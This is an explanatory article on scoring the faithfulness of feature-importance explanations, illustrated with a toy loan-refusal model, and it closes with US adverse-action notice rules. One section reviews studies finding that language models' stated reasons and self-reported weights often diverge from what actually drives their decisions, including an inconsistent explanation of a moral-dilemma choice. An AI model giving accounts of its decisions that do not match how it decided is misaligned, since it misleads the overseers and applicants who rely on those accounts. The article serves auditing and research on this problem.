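You can find out which applies by recalculating the importances for the decision itself, using the same replacement values as in the check. In the first example, the third feature's Shapley value drops to zero, so the conflict disappears. In the second, the conflict remains, so the bank has to stop describing the zero as a lack of influence.

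## Scoring faithfulness with numbers

Researchers can check by hand whether a claim about a single case is true, but to compare explainers over thousands of cases they use scores. Most scores measure how the model's output changes when the input is altered in a fixed way. In the formulas below, s(x) is the model's output for case x, and for the loan model it is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

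### Removing features or keeping only them

Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used scores in 2020, for explanations that pick out words in a text. For a set R of named features, Shanklin and colleagues restate them as

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the output should fall when the named features are gone. Low sufficiency is good, because the output should hold up when only they remain. In the loan example, "removing" a feature means giving it the value of a person with none of the three problems. For applicant 1, who has all three:

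| Named features | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 |

With this model and this reference person, comprehensiveness is 1 exactly when the named features include a change set, and sufficiency is 0 exactly when they include a sufficient set. Neither score penalises extra features, so an explanation that names every feature gets the best possible score on both. One remedy is to compare explanations of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues also averaged each score over several fixed lengths, from the top 1% of a text's words to the top 50%.

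The scores also depend on the reference person. Suppose the reference has missed a payment but has no other problem. Applicant 2's high debt ratio alone then gets a perfect sufficiency of 0, because it combines with the reference's missed payment to trigger Rule 2. But applicant 2 missed no payments and would get the loan with the same debt ratio and a higher income.

### Scoring the numbers themselves

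Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, treats importances as predictions. If we remove the features in a set S, the output should drop by the sum of their importances φᵢ. The score is the mean squared error of these predictions:

infidelity = average over S of (sum of φᵢ for i in S − [s(x) − s(x with S removed)])²

Zero is perfect. (The general version also covers changes of any size, and multiplies each importance by the size of the change.) Somebody has to choose which sets to remove, and for applicant 1 the choice decides which explanation wins:

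| Importances of A, B, C | One feature removed at a time | All seven combinations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Shapley value of the guarantee: 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.056 | 0.095 |
| FFA: 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.286 |

Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it also predicts that removing B and C together changes nothing, when doing so leads to approval. FFA correctly counts sufficient sets, but it comes last in both columns because that count is not a prediction of how far the output would drop.

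Two other scores measure only whether larger importances go with larger drops. Faithfulness correlation draws random sets of features of a fixed size and computes the correlation between their summed importances and the drops. The faithfulness estimate uses single features instead of sets. Both scores range from −1 to 1.

Correlation ignores the scale of the importances and any constant added to them, which makes these scores lenient. Removing A, B and C one at a time from applicant 1 gives drops of 1, 0 and 0. All three explanations in the table correlate perfectly with these drops, and so would importances of 100, 99 and 99. The correlation is undefined if all the drops are equal. This happens to faithfulness correlation with sets of two for applicant 1, because removing any pair of features leads to approval. Equal drops are less common when a model outputs a probability, but the score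 then describes the probability rather than the decision.

### Explanations in rule form

Sanjoy Dasgupta, Nave Frost and Michal Moshkovitz take a different approach in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They leave the case as it is and look at other cases:

- Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision.
- Sufficiency is the probability that another case to which the explanation *applies* gets the same decision, even if that case has a different explanation.

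Suppose a program labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. Consistency concerns the photographs that the program explains by a zebra, whereas sufficiency concerns every photograph with a zebra in it, including one that the program explains by a baobab tree. (This sufficiency is a probability, so high is good, unlike DeYoung's.)

In the population where other problems are common, the anchor "high debt ratio" has a consistency of 1, because nobody who gets it as their explanation gets a loan. Its sufficiency is the same as its precision, 0.96. Consistency doesn't count the applicants with a high debt ratio who get a loan, because their explanation is a different anchor.

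Consistency measures how well a reader could guess the decision from the explanation alone. SHAP scores are perfectly consistent because they add up to the output minus a constant, so two cases with identical scores have identical outputs. LIME has no such guarantee. Perfect consistency is only weak evidence in SHAP's favour, though, because an explainer that gave income a score of 1 for every refusal and 0 for every approval would also be perfectly consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues also show that consistency can't be verified from samples if explanations hardly ever repeat, because there is then rarely a second case to compare.

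Both scores depend on the population. In one of their examples, an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

A related test uses explanations as classifiers and counts how often they wrongly predict a positive decision. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), LIME's false positive rate was 19.8% on FICO credit data, 15.7% on German credit data and 3.3% on a third loan dataset, while every rule-based explanation method had a rate of zero. Tests like this favour long rules, because an unnecessary condition, such as "not C" in Rule 2, makes a rule cover fewer people but never makes it wrong about those it still covers.

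### An exact score for tree models

The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds random noise to the top-ranked features and averages the size of the change in output. Programs normally estimate it by sampling. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, square the change instead:

PG²(x, S) = average of (f(x′) − f(x))², where x′ is x with noise added to the features in S

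PGI squared is the average of PG² over the top feature, the top two, and so on, up to all features. It depends only on the order of the features, and higher is better.

For the loan model, let the noise flip each chosen feature with probability 1/2. PG² is then simply the chance that the decision reverses. For applicant 2, whose payment record (B) is irrelevant:

| Ranking | Top feature | Top two | All three | PGI squared |
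|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 0.625 |
| A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0.542 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 0.375 |

The best ranking puts the irrelevant feature last but scores only 0.625, so a score well below 1 doesn't show that a ranking is bad.

Squaring makes exact calculation possible. The output of a tree ensemble is a sum of leaf values, one from each tree, and the square of a sum expands into products of pairs. The absolute value in the original PGI can't be expanded this way. For each pair, the program needs only the probability that the noisy case reaches both leaves. Each leaf confines each feature on its path to an interval, and the noise is independent across features, so this probability is the product of each feature's chance of landing where the two intervals overlap. The computing time grows with the square of the total number of nodes. The same calculation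 should work for a weighted rule ensemble whose conditions are thresholds, since each rule also confines features to intervals.

Gajewski and colleagues compared exact values with sampling on models of wine quality, house prices and Parkinson's symptoms, giving both methods about the same computing time. For single trees, ordinary sampling was off by 6–16% on average. For ensembles of up to 40 trees, it was off by only 1–2%, and sampling with more evenly spread points was off by at most 0.4%. Exactness therefore mattered least for the larger models, because the exact method is so slow on them that thousands of samples can be drawn in the same time.

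They also used the exact values to build rankings, adding at each step the feature that increases PG² most. For the ensembles, the top feature matched SHAP's in only 13–57% of cases, depending on the data and the amount of noise. The new rankings nearly always beat SHAP on PGI squared, which is unsurprising because the method builds them to do well on it. On other tests the advantage mostly disappeared. When Gajewski and colleagues replaced the top features with random values, the new rankings did better on house prices with small noise and about equally well on the other two datasets. When they trained new models without the top features, SHAP's rankings did better. (Like Sirocchi and Verda's test, which also trained new models, this says little about the original one.)

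### Three explanations, three winners

Disagreements like this are to be expected. According to Shanklin and colleagues, defining a score means choosing which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the output for each, and how to combine the judgments.

| Score | Altered inputs | What counts as a good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | named features removed | a large drop | one comparison |
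| Sufficiency (DeYoung) | only named features kept | a small drop | one comparison |
| Infidelity | chosen sets changed | a drop close to the predicted one | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of one size removed | larger drops for larger importances | correlation |
| PGI | noise added to top-ranked features | a large change in either direction | mean |

Any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The proof's example is a model with four yes/no features. All four are "yes" in the case to explain, and removing a feature changes it to "no".

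| Features still "yes" | Output |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
| 3, 4 | 6 |

This section compares three explanations. Infidelity uses all four importances and removes one feature at a time, while the other two scores treat the top two features as the named ones.

| Importances of features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
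|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation's scores are exactly the drops in output from removing one feature at a time, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two features gives an output of just 1. Removing feature 3 alone lowers the output by 2, and removing feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Applicant 1's missed payment and low income are a more extreme case because they matter only as a pair.

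The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its output. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the scores test different claims, so measuring each score more precisely would not make them agree. This fits Gajewski's results, in which removing the sampling error did not settle which ranking was better.

### When the right answer is known

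A more direct test is to explain a model whose workings are known and compare the explanation with the correct answer. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) does this with 1,000 random classifiers for credit data. Each classifier is a single rule with two, four, six or eight conditions, and the test is whether an explainer can recover the rule. The rule is a fair answer key for the cases that satisfy it because, with only one rule, every condition is necessary unless it is redundant.

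When there is more than one rule, the features in the rule that fired make a poor answer key. Only an explainer that lists exactly those features is sure of full marks. For applicant 1, the key is {A, C}. An explainer that answers {A, B} would lose marks, although those two features also guarantee the refusal. An explainer that correctly lists all three features as relevant would lose marks too. For applicant 3, the key is {A, B, C}, so the correct answer, {A, B}, counts as incomplete, and an explainer gains a mark for naming income, which is irrelevant.

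A better answer key matches what the explanation claims. If the explanation claims that a set of features is enough for the decision, any sufficient set should count as correct. If it lists the features that mattered, the key should be the relevant features. Numerical importances need a key that uses the same definition and replacement values, or the test will count a difference in definition as an error.

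An additive model avoids much of this trouble because its features don't interact. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues used one that ranks search results by adding up a separate contribution from each of 100 features. The LIME variant that came closest to these known contributions depended on how many samples the explainer drew and whether the document ranked second or tenth.

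### Answers taken from the data

Many benchmarks derive the correct feature importances from the formula that generated the data, then train a model on the data and explain that model. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) warns that the trained model may not match the formula, in which case the test counts the mismatch as the explainer's error.

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) tested six explainers on trees and forests trained on 24 synthetic datasets with two features. In half the datasets, the label depended on both features through an "exactly one of" rule, and in the other half it depended on feature 1 alone. They report that explainers that fit a simple local model gave too much importance to irrelevant features, and that the SHAP methods always favoured one feature over the other.

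Ayad and colleagues' own results show why such verdicts need care. In one dataset, only feature 1 determined the label, but feature 2 was perfectly correlated with it. The tree put all its weight on feature 1, the forest split its weight 49% to 51%, and both were 100% accurate. The same key was used for both models, but it can't be right for both. In another dataset, they had flipped each label with probability 1/2. The tree relied entirely on feature 2, but the key gave feature 1 ten times as much importance, so a perfectly faithful explanation of that tree would have failed the test.

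*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses keys such as "4, 2, 1, 0" for the four features of a synthetic dataset. LIME scored 0.993 for closeness to the key on one dataset and 0.000 on another, while SHAP scored 0.223 and 0.315 on the same two. Swings this large may reflect the keys as much as the explainers, because one key serves every case in a dataset. No single key could be right for the loan model, since income is necessary for applicant 2's refusal and irrelevant to applicant 3's.

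*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) offers a sensible solution to the first problem. It trains a random forest on synthetic data and keeps separate records of which features matter in the data and which matter in the forest. Only agreement with the forest's record counts as faithfulness.

### Putting the scores to the test

A model whose workings are known can test scores as well as explainers, because a good score should rate a correct explanation as perfect. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested four scores this way, using decision trees that predict a number from the shapes in an image. They trained one tree on 50,000 images with black backgrounds and another on 50,000 with textured backgrounds, then scored the explanations of 2,000 more images from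 each set. One of the scores, region perturbation, removes parts of the image in order of importance and averages the drop in output.

| Score | Perfect value, according to the study | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

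Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use. But their supposedly perfect explanation consists of the pixels tested on the image's path through the tree, each weighted by how much its test helped to sort the training data. This again treats the fired rule as the correct answer, and the weights don't measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed. The explanation may therefore have deserved some of its low scores. A score that averages drops in output also can't realistically be expected to reach 1, as applicant 2's best ranking showed.

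The comparison between the two columns is stronger evidence, since the faults of the key are much the same in both. On a black background, a removed pixel looks like more background. On a textured one it leaves a black hole, which the tree never met in training. Both correlation scores fell sharply and infidelity exploded. (The study describes all four scores as significantly worse on the textured images, but region perturbation actually rose slightly.)

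A score can also overrate an explainer that works in a similar way to the score. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three explainers on 32 datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. They grouped the results by model accuracy and by whether all the models were right or wrong about a case. The group averages for the faithfulness estimate were 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME.

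Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and reports the change in output, which is almost exactly what the faithfulness estimate checks, as Pereira and colleagues note. The three explainers scored nearly the same on a second measure, which removes features cumulatively in order of importance. Ablation's high scores on the faithfulness estimate can hide gaps in its explanations. For Applicant 1, ablation is the same as leave-one-out, so it gets a perfect estimate of 1 even though it gives no importance to the missed payment or the low income. Kernel SHAP's low scores may partly reflect its small budget of 200 samples per case, since the datasets averaged 93 features.

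Faithfulness scores also vary with the dataset. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations of many about equally accurate models, using a rank correlation that averages about 0 for random importances. SHAP and LIME scored 0.63 and 0.71 on house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality. So a score of 0.3 might be poor for one dataset and typical for another.

None of these scores shows whether an explanation helps anyone. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. No version was best on every score, and the scores poorly predicted how clear people found the explanations. The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. These results don't show that the scores are bad measures of faithfulness,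 because an explanation's usefulness is separate from its faithfulness.

### Applicants who could not exist

Removing features from tabular data can also produce unrealistic inputs. Suppose again that everyone with a low income also has a high debt ratio. Removing applicant 2's debt ratio then creates an impossible applicant with a low income and modest debts, whom the rules approve. This approval at least follows from a policy if people wrote the rules, but if the rules were learned, no training case influenced how they treat such an applicant, so the score partly measures accidental behavior.

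A checker can discard comparisons that break a known constraint and report how many are left. It can also take the replacement values together from real records that match the features being kept. This second method has the same drawback as conditional Shapley values, because an overdraft that no rule mentions would get credit for the high debt ratio that comes with it.

Default rules cause a different problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn about models that assign a case to one class whenever it fits no other, because altering a case in that class usually leaves it there. In the loan model, approval is the default class. For an approved applicant with no problems, replacing any values with those of the problem-free reference doesn't change the prediction, so every explanation scores 0 for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Scoring explanations of approvals therefore requires a refused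 applicant as the reference.

### Which score for which claim

For a modest set of rules, computing the sufficient sets and change sets is better than any score. Where that takes too long, or the rules are secret, the score should match what the explanation claims:

| Claim | Score | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| "These features were enough for the decision" | sufficiency (DeYoung) | use the replacement values most likely to reverse the decision |
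| "Without these features, the decision would have been different" | comprehensiveness | try smaller sets too, since extra features cost nothing |
| "Anyone who fits this rule gets this decision" | sufficiency (Dasgupta) | measure it on the people the model will actually judge |
| "You can tell the decision from the explanation" | consistency | check that explanations repeat often enough to compare |
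| "Removing a feature lowers the output by this much" | infidelity | state which combinations of features the test removes |
| "The features at the top of the list move the output most" | PGI, or PGI squared for tree-based regression | choose noise large enough to cross the thresholds |

The faithfulness estimate is suitable only for testing the claim that features with higher importance have larger effects when changed alone. Any of these scores is easier to interpret alongside the scores of random explanations of the same length and, if possible, of the best explanation available. For example, Applicant 2's 0.625 is the best score any ranking can get, although it looks mediocre by itself.

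## Checking the importances a language model states for its own decisions

Suppose the bank uses a language model to make its loan decisions. The bank puts Rules 1 and 2 in the prompt, describes each applicant in words, and asks for a decision and the features that influenced it. For applicant 1, the model might refuse the loan and give the high debt ratio and low income as reasons.

That answer looks like the explanations in earlier sections, but nobody calculated it from the rules. A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by repeatedly adding a likely next word. The explanation may match whatever produced the decision, but nothing in this process forces it to, so the bank has to test whether it does.

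The bank can't assume that the model follows the rules in the prompt, either. The model might instead refuse anyone with at least two of the three problems. It would still refuse all three applicants, and it would differ from the bank's rules on only one of the eight possible combinations: a person with a missed payment and a low income but no high debt ratio, whom the bank's rules approve. Under this "at least two" policy, no single feature is necessary for applicant 1's refusal. The explanation "A lower debt ratio would have got you the loan" would therefore be wrong about the model, even though it follows from the rules in the prompt.

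### Measuring what the model follows

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on many cases that vary the features systematically, as in a counterfactual check.
2. Estimate from its decisions which rule or weights it follows.
3. Ask for its rule or weights in a separate conversation, so that it can't work them out from its earlier decisions.
4. Compare the two.

When the model chooses between two options, researchers usually estimate the weights by logistic regression:

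log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here p is the chance of choosing the first option, dᵢ is how far that option exceeds the other on attribute i, and wᵢ is the weight of that attribute. Fitting finds the weights that best reproduce the choices. The weights describe the model's general policy, while the product wᵢdᵢ shows how much attribute i counted in a particular choice.

Decisions don't always determine the weights. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the loan rules lead to refusal exactly when 2A + B + C is at least 3, which is also exactly when 3A + 2B + 2C is at least 5. A model that reports weights of 3, 2 and 2 is therefore as accurate as one that reports 2, 1 and 1. Attributes with many possible values narrow the possible weights much further.

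### Rules that GPT-3 could follow but not state

An early version of this test used rules instead of weights. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduced ArticulateRules, a set of tasks in which a model labels short strings of words according to a simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". The prompt gives labelled examples, and the model must either label a new string or state the rule. The researchers also altered the strings in 15 ways, such as changing a word's case or misspelling it, to find out which rule a model followed.

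GPT-3 was fine-tuned (trained further on examples) until it classified both ordinary and altered strings with at least 95% accuracy on ten tasks. When it was asked to state the rule in its own words, none of its 200 answers was correct. When it chose between a correct and an incorrect statement of the rule, it beat chance on only five of the ten tasks. Training it on correct explanations of the other rules helped little, and it still scored 0% on seven tasks.

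GPT-4, with no fine-tuning, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds of rule it applied best. The researchers did most of the work by June 2023, so these results are dated. The results also don't show how GPT-4 found the rules. The prompt contained the labelled examples, and the researchers found that 16 were enough for a person to deduce any of the rules. GPT-4 may have deduced them the same way, which requires no knowledge of its own behaviour.

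Stating a rule correctly doesn't prove that the model used it. Sherburn and colleagues point out that a model that states the rule "contains 'lizard'" could be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", and nobody would notice without testing the made-up word.

### Reported weights against measured weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to keep the evidence out of the prompt. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between flats, and random weights from −100 to 100 for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing the models the weights. They then measured the weights each model used in 50 new choices per character and, in separate conversations, asked the model to report them.

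| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Measured weights with the intended ones | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with measured ones | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported with measured, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, a model couldn't guess them from common sense, and the original models' reports were almost useless. The trained models' reports were better but still rough. A correlation of 0.5 means the reports account for about a quarter of the variation in the measured weights, and 0.75 means a little over half. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

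The last row comes from a second round of training, in which the models were trained on the correct weights for half of the characters and then reported on the other half. This training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had never learned. The models chose for these characters using their own assumptions about what each one would like, and the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is probably the most useful result for a bank, which can't train a model on the correct weights for every decision it will make.

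A language model can learn to weigh features as intended and still report those weights poorly. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the first experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. Early in training, the largest model's measured weights already correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reported weights correlated at only 0.25 with the measured ones. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to report its weights. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports stayed poor. For two of them, the correlation between reported and measured weights ended up negative, which the researchers can't explain.

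### Naming what mattered most

People usually want the reasons for one decision, not a table of weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as two drugs, and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

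Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80.4% of the time, so the models were fairly systematic. But the attribute a model named had the largest fitted contribution in only 61.0% of cases. With reasoning switched on, the match improved on all three topics for three of the models and got worse on all three for Ministral.

In some of these mismatches, the top two contributions were nearly equal. The named attribute differed from the one with the largest fitted contribution in 42% of cases where the top two were closest, compared with 11% where they were furthest apart. Freedman and Toni tested 314 of the mismatches by removing one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. The named attribute therefore often influenced the choice, but the fitted weights were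 a better guide to which attribute mattered most. The models also almost never named a clearly irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

A model may name the features that ought to matter rather than the ones it used. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) ranked features by the importance the model stated, by their measured effect on its decisions, and by their statistical link to the true outcome. The stated rankings matched the outcome-based rankings better than the measured-effect rankings did. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between stated and measured importance was only 0.25.

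Models can also explain a decision by editing the case so that the decision should change. Running the model on the edited case shows whether it does. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits changed their own decisions more reliably. When prompts guided the models with rationales, the edits were smaller and agreed better with human reasons, but they were less faithful.

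### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation in ordinary prose may contain no weights to compare. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead test whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related cases. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of patients who might have heart disease. A model answered a question about each case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then saw a related case that differed in at most two features and predicted the first model's answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

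normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 1/3, because they close a third of the gap to perfect prediction. A negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, raising their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. The models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and the average score was 43% on diabetes data but 6% on moral dilemmas.

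No predictor can score 100% when a model answers the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would score about 78%. The explanations scored 36%, so random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

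Some misleading explanations are less bad than that one because they are true. If the bank's model follows the rules exactly and explains applicant 1's refusal by the high debt ratio and the low income, it names a set of features that was sufficient for the refusal. A predictor may still expect a higher income to lead to approval, and the explanation then gets a lower score even though it is true. A bank that uses this test should ask its model to state whether the features were sufficient or necessary for the decision.

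### What the observer already knows

An observer can predict a model well from general knowledge, without learning anything from the model's explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the output of text classifiers. They chose texts so that each classifier classified half of them correctly, which means an observer who always gave the correct answer would match the classifier 50% of the time. On several datasets, language models that saw only the task and the class names matched it more than 70% of the time, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Explanations changed few of their predictions.

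Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" blocked this shortcut, but the best-scoring "explanation" then only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, using several predictors, and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

Mayne and colleagues subtracted how well the predictor does without the explanation, which removes much of this problem. But an explanation can also supply general knowledge, such as that heart disease becomes more common with age. To measure this effect, they replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family gave for the same answer.

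| Model family | Score with own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were always better than those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that a model has information about itself that outsiders lack. The advantage is small, though, because any capable model's explanation of the same answer would have provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

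Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern for three smaller models that answered questions about a passage. Explanations written after the answer raised a predictor's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, whereas step-by-step reasoning written before it raised accuracy by 18 to 24. One model's reasoning added 24 points when the predictor used it to predict that model and 18 on average when the predictor used it to predict the others, so most of what the reasoning conveyed was evidently about the passage.

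Explanations may be less reliable outside neat yes/no tasks. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in one of 30.

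They then trained models on thousands of such findings. Training models to explain behaviour in free text produced explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training models to say whether a given edit would change the behaviour worked much better and carried over to new kinds of prompts. Even so, the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a different model that had only read the conversation. When two models were trained on identical data about one of them, the one learning about itself had no advantage.

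Together with the small gap in the table, this suggests treating a model's account of its decision much like one from a well-informed outsider. It can help identify features worth testing, but it deserves little extra trust for coming from the model itself.

### Recalling a rule and following it

A model can also report its weights correctly without observing anything about its decisions. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to use certain weights might also have trained it to report them, with no "looking inward". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the same possibility and set a stricter standard, under which a report counts as introspection only if it depends on internal states that the input doesn't reveal and the model represents those states as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast,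 holds that models that learned to take risks from examples and then described themselves as risk-seeking must have used privileged access to their own internals.

A bank that has measured its model's weights can check a report against them, wherever the report came from. The source matters when the bank relies on reports it hasn't checked, because a memorised description can go out of date if further training changes the decisions but not the description.

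Atkinson and colleagues tested whether models that report their decision weights accurately differ internally from those that don't. They trained small add-ons to the Qwen model, half of which reported accurately, and measured which parts of each add-on mattered for deciding and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Scores in the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't yet show whether a particular model's reports are trustworthy.

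Recall is even easier when the rules are in the prompt, because the model can copy them. Instructions can also affect decisions in ways their wording doesn't suggest. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model invented a file name because the prompt included the instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. Quoting the instruction would not have revealed this effect.

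The bank can instead run the model several times on each of the eight possible applicants, with the features in different orders and wordings. It can then compute the sufficient sets from the model's decisions and compare the model's stated reasons with those sets. If the model refuses the applicant with a missed payment, a low income and modest debts, it isn't following the bank's rules, even if it states them accurately.

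## Choosing the reasons given for a refused loan

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (U.S. Code, *Scope of prohibition*), a lender in the United States must tell a loan applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses the loan, it must either give specific reasons or explain that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. Lenders call the notice of refusal an adverse action notice.

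Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, asks for the principal reasons. As America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives more detail in its official comments, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored".
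- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough.
- If a single factor triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name it.

These requirements still apply in late 2026, although a revised Regulation B took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Among other changes, the revision removed liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to the notices, and Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the duty to give reasons is intact. In an earlier circular, the CFPB had warned lenders that use AI not to pick inaccurate reasons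 from a sample checklist. The agency withdrew its circulars on this subject in 2025, but the accuracy requirement doesn't depend on them.

### From a ranking to a short list

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a procedure that they developed at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. It has four steps:

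1. Combine closely related features into factors that an applicant would recognize, such as "past-due accounts".
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. Use baseline Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

The score is the log-odds of default, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the applicant's predicted chance of default. Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated credit card applications, refusing anyone with a predicted chance above 25%. The reference applicant had the 75th-percentile value of every feature and a 1.6% chance of default. The table gives each factor's share of the difference for two refused applicants.

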